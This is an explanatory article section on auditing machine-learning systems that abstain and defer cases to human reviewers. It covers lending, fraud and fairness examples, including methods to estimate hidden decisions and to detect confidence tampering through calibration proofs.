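*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test for outside auditors who pay for each query, built around such a tolerance. After every case, the auditor compares how well the results fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap within it. The auditor reports a violation when a gap above the tolerance fits 16 times better, and compliance when a gap within it fits 4.75 times better. If neither happens within 4,000 cases, the audit is inconclusive.

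The researchers tested this on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They compared men and women with a tolerance of five points, and ran each audit 20 times.

| True gap | What the auditor compared | Average cases used | Audits that found the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | Share predicted to be high earners | 191 | 100% |
| 9.2 points | Share predicted to be high earners | 2,349 | 75% |
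| 7.5 points | The same share, among actual high earners only | 2,751 | 20% |

All the other audits in the table were inconclusive, and none wrongly cleared a model. The fixed test in the last row was right every time, but it used every case in the pool, so errors were very unlikely. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error rates for their stopping rule.

An audit can need fewer cases when the auditor has more access to the model. The average in the second row fell from 2,349 cases to 708 when the auditor could see the model's raw scores instead of only its yes-or-no predictions. But the audit of raw scores tests for a gap in average scores, which is not the same as a gap in decisions. In some other comparisons, the audit was inconclusive with raw scores even though it had usually reached a conclusion with predictions alone.

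### Decisions and outcomes that nobody sees

Even a complete log leaves gaps in what the lender knows:

| What happened | Is the system's answer known? | Is it known whether the applicant would repay? |
|---|---|---|
| The system approved | Yes | Yes, eventually |
| The system denied | Yes | No |
| The system abstained and a reviewer approved | Only if the lender recorded it | Yes, eventually |
| The system abstained and a reviewer denied | Only if the lender recorded it | No |

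**Recording the hidden decision** fills the middle column. This takes almost no extra work in a system like the lender's, which computes an answer for every application before withholding some answers. An auditor who relies on this record must assume that it is complete and that nobody has edited it. The record does not show whether the hidden answer was right.

The lender can learn more by **having both the system and reviewers decide a random sample of files**. The reviewers don't see the system's answers, and the auditor compares the two sets of decisions. The sample must be random because reviewers who choose their own files may pick easy or suspicious ones.

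This comparison uses the reviewers' answers as the standard, but those answers may be wrong. On group B's withheld files, the model would be right 64% of the time. If reviewers are right on 90% of the same files and the two make mistakes independently, they will agree on 61%. If reviewers are right on only 70%, agreement falls to 56%. The reviewers' mistakes would then make the model look worse on group B, even though its accuracy had not changed.

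Comparing answers cannot show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a lender that tests its model only on approved loans will overestimate the model's accuracy, because those loans went to the applicants the model rated safest. They could check their own methods properly because they had rare data on small loans that a lender had approved at random.

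The lender could do the same by randomly approving a few applicants its system would deny. If these applicants have a 10% chance of repaying, approving one costs 9 units on average and denying one costs 1, so each random approval costs 8 units more than a denial. Twenty a week would cost an extra 160 units, a tenth of what the lender saves by abstaining. The lender should keep these loans small, because a default hurts the borrower too.

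A cheaper method gives extra weight to the approved loans that most resemble rejected ones. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) gives the example of an application with an 80% chance of rejection. If the lender approves it, it counts five times, representing itself and four similar applications that the lender rejected. This method assumes that approved and rejected applicants with the same file are equally likely to repay.

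That assumption often fails when people make the decisions. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom staff reject because of a court judgment that is not in the model's data. The lender's reviewers likewise ask for bank statements that are not given to the model, so the applicants they approve are probably safer than they appear from the recorded data. Recording what the reviewers saw would reduce this problem. Approving applicants at random avoids it, because the selection does not depend on what is in the bank statements.

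Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated a model's performance by repeatedly filling in rejected applicants' outcomes, using prior knowledge of how often such applicants default. Using these estimates to decide how many loans to approve raised profit by about 8%. Using rejected applications to improve the model itself produced only modest gains.

In other settings, outcomes are obtainable but expensive, as when a hospital pays specialists to check some of its old scans. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) combine a small set of checked records with many unchecked ones and use a regression to fill in the missing outcomes. In two health audits, this roughly halved the variance of the results, about as much as checking twice as many records would. The method would be riskier for the lender, whose known outcomes come only from people it approved.

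### Using the threshold as an experiment

An auditor can also compare cases just above and just below the confidence threshold. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) does this with a method called regression discontinuity. If the threshold is 80%, an applicant at 79% confidence is much like one at 81%, but the first goes to a reviewer and the second gets an automated decision. If the final decisions are right noticeably more often just below the threshold, deferral is probably the reason.

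The auditor needs the confidence recorded for each case and must assume that nothing else changes at the threshold. The result applies only to cases near the threshold, so good reviewing at 79% confidence does not prove that reviewers help at 55%.

The lender's policy allows a better test. Reviewers take files between 75% and 80% confidence only when they have time, and the system decides the rest of that range. If the lender chooses at random which of these files to review, it can compare the reviewed files with the automated ones. A review in this range saves at most half a unit on average, so choosing at random loses very little.

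### Estimating accuracy without the hidden decisions

An outside auditor may not be able to see the predictions a system withheld when it abstained, because the supplier treats its model as a trade secret. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) developed a way to estimate a system's counterfactual score, which is how accurate it would be if it could not abstain. One of their examples is an agency that wants to know whether a tool for predicting reoffending is equally accurate across demographic groups, including on the cases it passed to judges.

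The estimate takes three steps:

1. Using the cases that the system answered, fit a model that predicts m, the chance that the system's answer is right for a given file.
2. Fit a second model that predicts a, the chance that the system answers at all.
3. Give every withheld case the value m. Give every answered case the value m + (s − m) ÷ a, where s is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then average all the values.

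Suppose there are 25 similar files. The system answers five of them, so a is 0.2, and it gets four of the five right. The first model sets m too low, at 70%. Each right answer counts as 2.2, the wrong one as −2.8 and each of the 20 withheld files as 0.7. The total is 20, so the third step corrects the estimate from 70% to 80%.

Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either of the two models is, though it fails if both are wrong. In a simulation with 2,000 cases, 95% confidence intervals based on simple linear models missed the true value every time, while those based on more flexible models missed it 5% of the time, the intended rate. Intervals based on the first model alone missed it in at least 64% of runs, even when that model was flexible.

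The same simulation shows why selective error can be a poor guide to the hidden decisions. One system would have been right on 86% of all cases and the other on 74%, a difference of 12 points. On the cases they answered, they were right on 86% and 81%, a difference of only 5 points.

The estimator depends on two assumptions. The first is that an abstention may depend on what is in the file but not on whether the answer would have been right. An auditor can ensure this by using cases the developers did not use to train the system. The second is that every kind of file has some chance of getting an answer.

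A fixed threshold violates the second assumption. The lender's system never answers at 70% confidence, so an outsider can't tell from the data whether it would be right about all of those applicants or none. Choe and colleagues propose that regulators require suppliers to reveal the hidden decision on a small, agreed share of abstentions. At 5%, the lender would reveal 65 withheld decisions a week, 25 of them from group B. After four weeks, and once the outcomes were known, an auditor could estimate the model's accuracy on group B's withheld files to within about nine percentage points either way.

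Missing outcomes remain an obstacle for loans. The estimator requires data on whether each answer was right, and nobody knows whether a denied applicant would have repaid. The lender would still need to approve some applicants at random to find out.

Choe and colleagues also worry that suppliers will abstain to avoid blame. They cite a US regulator's investigation of 16 crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver in the last seconds. A safety record that counted only crashes with the system on at impact would leave these out.

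A system with a high counterfactual score can still abstain poorly. In another of their examples, two systems each answer 60 of 100 cases. The first would have been right on 80% of the cases it withheld, and the second on 60%. The first has the higher counterfactual score, 90% against 80%, and is the better choice if no reviewer is available. But it also abstains needlessly more often, in 32 cases against 24.

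### Letting random checks determine what to automate

Random checks can also decide whether a system gets to act at all. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, applies this idea to payments, which a company can approve automatically, block automatically or send to an analyst. The system may act on a range of scores only if recent checks show that it makes few enough mistakes there. The procedure works as follows:

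1. Managers set a maximum error rate for each automatic action, such as 2% fraud among approved payments.
2. Analysts check a random sample of payments, including ones that the system would approve on its own.
3. As the true outcomes arrive, the company calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible given the sample.
4. It adds an allowance for change since the sample, equal to the assumed change per day multiplied by the average age of the evidence in days.
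5. If the total is within the maximum, the system may act on that range of scores. Everything else goes to an analyst.

In one day's record from a test on online payments, analysts had checked 6,643 payments in one score range and found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The highest plausible fraud rate was 1.9%, so the system could approve payments in that range. It approved 2,777 payments that day. Analysts decided the other 490 and checked a random 308 of the automatic approvals, so they handled 24.4% of all payments. No score range qualified for automatic blocking.

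Deng tested the framework on three public datasets, with no allowance for change:

| Dataset | Decided automatically | Handled by an analyst, including random checks |
|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 43.1% |

For online payments, analysts handled the smallest share of cases at the middle of three random checking rates. They handled 23.2% of cases when they checked 10% at random, compared with 27.0% when they checked 5% and 37.6% when they checked 30%. The system lacked the evidence to act when analysts checked too few cases, while checking too many took up their time.

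Automation depends heavily on the allowance for change. When Deng assumed that fraud among approved online payments might rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, automation fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. No one can determine the right allowance from the data. Deng proves that old outcomes and current scores cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how much has changed.

The lender has a harder version of this problem because defaults take so long to appear. Let q be the error rate that its checks find and p the highest rate it will accept. Deng's method then requires about this many checks for 95% confidence in a single test:

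n = ln(20) ÷ [q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))]

The lender stops automating any kind of case that the system gets wrong more than 20% of the time. If checks find errors in 10% of cases, the lender needs to check about 80 cases to rule out an error rate above 20%. If the evidence is a year old and the error rate might have risen by five points since, the checks must rule out a rate above 15%, which requires checking about 275 cases.

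These checks would take reviewers' time away from the withheld files. Checking 5% of the 8,700 automated decisions would add 435 files a week, a third of what the reviewers can handle even with overtime. Checking 1% would add 87 files a week.

Deng's study simulated both the random checks and the delays, so it doesn't show that any company has tried the framework in practice. The framework also limits the number of errors but not the money lost. In a further test on synthetic bank account applications, Deng predicted that a large allowance for change would end all automation, but more than 99% of decisions remained automatic. Each institution therefore has to justify its own allowance rather than borrow another's.

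### Detecting abstention used as a pretext

These methods all work best when the institution wants to know the truth. In 2025, Rabanser and colleagues showed that an institution can lower a model's confidence for chosen people without reducing the model's accuracy, so an auditor who checks only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

The tampering upsets the model's calibration. Suppose the lender's model assigns 65% confidence to its predictions for 100 ordinary applicants and 100 targeted ones. If it is right about 65 of the ordinary applicants and 93 of the targeted ones, its overall accuracy is 79%, 14 points above its confidence.

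Rabanser and colleagues built their detection scheme, Confidential Guardian, on this gap. The difficulty is that the institution will not show the auditor its model, and the auditor cannot trust confidence scores that the institution simply reports. The scheme solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has five steps:

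1. The auditor supplies a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes, preferably ones the institution has never seen.
2. The institution commits to one model. This works like putting the model in a sealed envelope, so the institution can't swap it later and the auditor can't look inside.
3. For each reference case, the institution proves that the committed model produced the confidence score.
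4. The proof sorts the cases into bands by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right.
5. The institution passes if the difference in every band is below a tolerance that the auditor has made public. The auditor learns only whether it passed.

The researchers tested the scheme on five datasets. In the loan data, the targeted people were applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. The average calibration error is the difference between confidence and accuracy, averaged across all bands and weighted by the number of cases in each.

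| Dataset | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | Average calibration error before and after | Error in the targeted band | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 3.3, 9.1 points | 37.2 points | 0.03 seconds |
| Photographs of objects | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 points | 58.5 points | Up to 333 seconds |
| Photographs of faces | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 32.9 points | 333 seconds |
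| Loans | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11.4 points | 0.42 seconds |
| Incomes | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9.2 points | 0.73 seconds |

In all five, accuracy hardly changed but the error in the targeted band was large. The proofs would take about an hour on a laptop for the 9,000 reference loans and about 18 days for the 4,741 faces, so the scheme is practical for lending models but slow for large image models.

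A tolerance based on average error can miss tampering. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an average error of one to three points may be normal for an untampered model. The loan and income models both stayed within three points after the tampering, so an auditor who checked only the average could have passed them. Checking each confidence band separately catches both but requires more data. In a band at 75% confidence, an untampered model's accuracy varies by chance by about eight points either way with 100 cases, and by three points with 800.

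The scheme also cannot detect tampering against people who are missing from the reference data. Detection became steadily less reliable as the researchers removed more of the targeted cases from that data. This is a particular danger in lending, since a dataset of past loans contains only people whom some lender approved. The auditor should count the cases from each group in each band before relying on a pass.

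A model trained on few examples of seasonal workers may be underconfident about them by accident, and this looks the same in an audit as tampering. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination, though the applicants wait needlessly in either case. The auditor could check whether the gap appeared with a particular update, whether it affects a group the institution has a motive to avoid, and whether the institution corrects the model once it knows about the gap.

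A pass covers only the committed model, so the auditor also needs evidence that live decisions come from that model, such as proofs for a random sample of real applications. A calibrated model can still abstain on the wrong cases if it ranks them poorly. Even when the model passes, the lender can leave one group's files sitting in the queue, which the auditor can detect only from the log.

### Warning signs

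| Warning sign | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One group's abstention rate jumps after an update | The new model is less confident about the group, or different people are applying | Run the old and new models on the same files |
| The system withholds files above the threshold | Logging errors, or staff diverting applications | Read the recorded reasons and ask who sent the files |
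| The model is right far more often than its confidence suggests for one group | Thin data, poor calibration or tampering | Compare confidence with accuracy in each band, and find out when the gap began |
| The system rarely abstains on a group but makes many errors on it | Overconfidence | Have reviewers decide a random sample of its automated cases |
| One group's applicants withdraw more often | Long waits, heavy demands for documents or deliberate discouragement | Follow a random sample of files from abstention to outcome |
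| Reviewers deny nearly every withheld file | They read an abstention as a denial, or can see the hidden prediction | Add old loans that were repaid to the queue |
| A chatbot refuses one group's questions more often | Missing information, or a rule that it applies unevenly | Send matched prompts with the relevant policy included |
| An audit finds no gap for a small group | Too few cases | Calculate the smallest gap that the sample could have detected |
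| A calibration audit passes but complaints continue | The reference data leaves out the people affected, or the delay comes after the abstention | Count the group's reference cases and compare waiting times |
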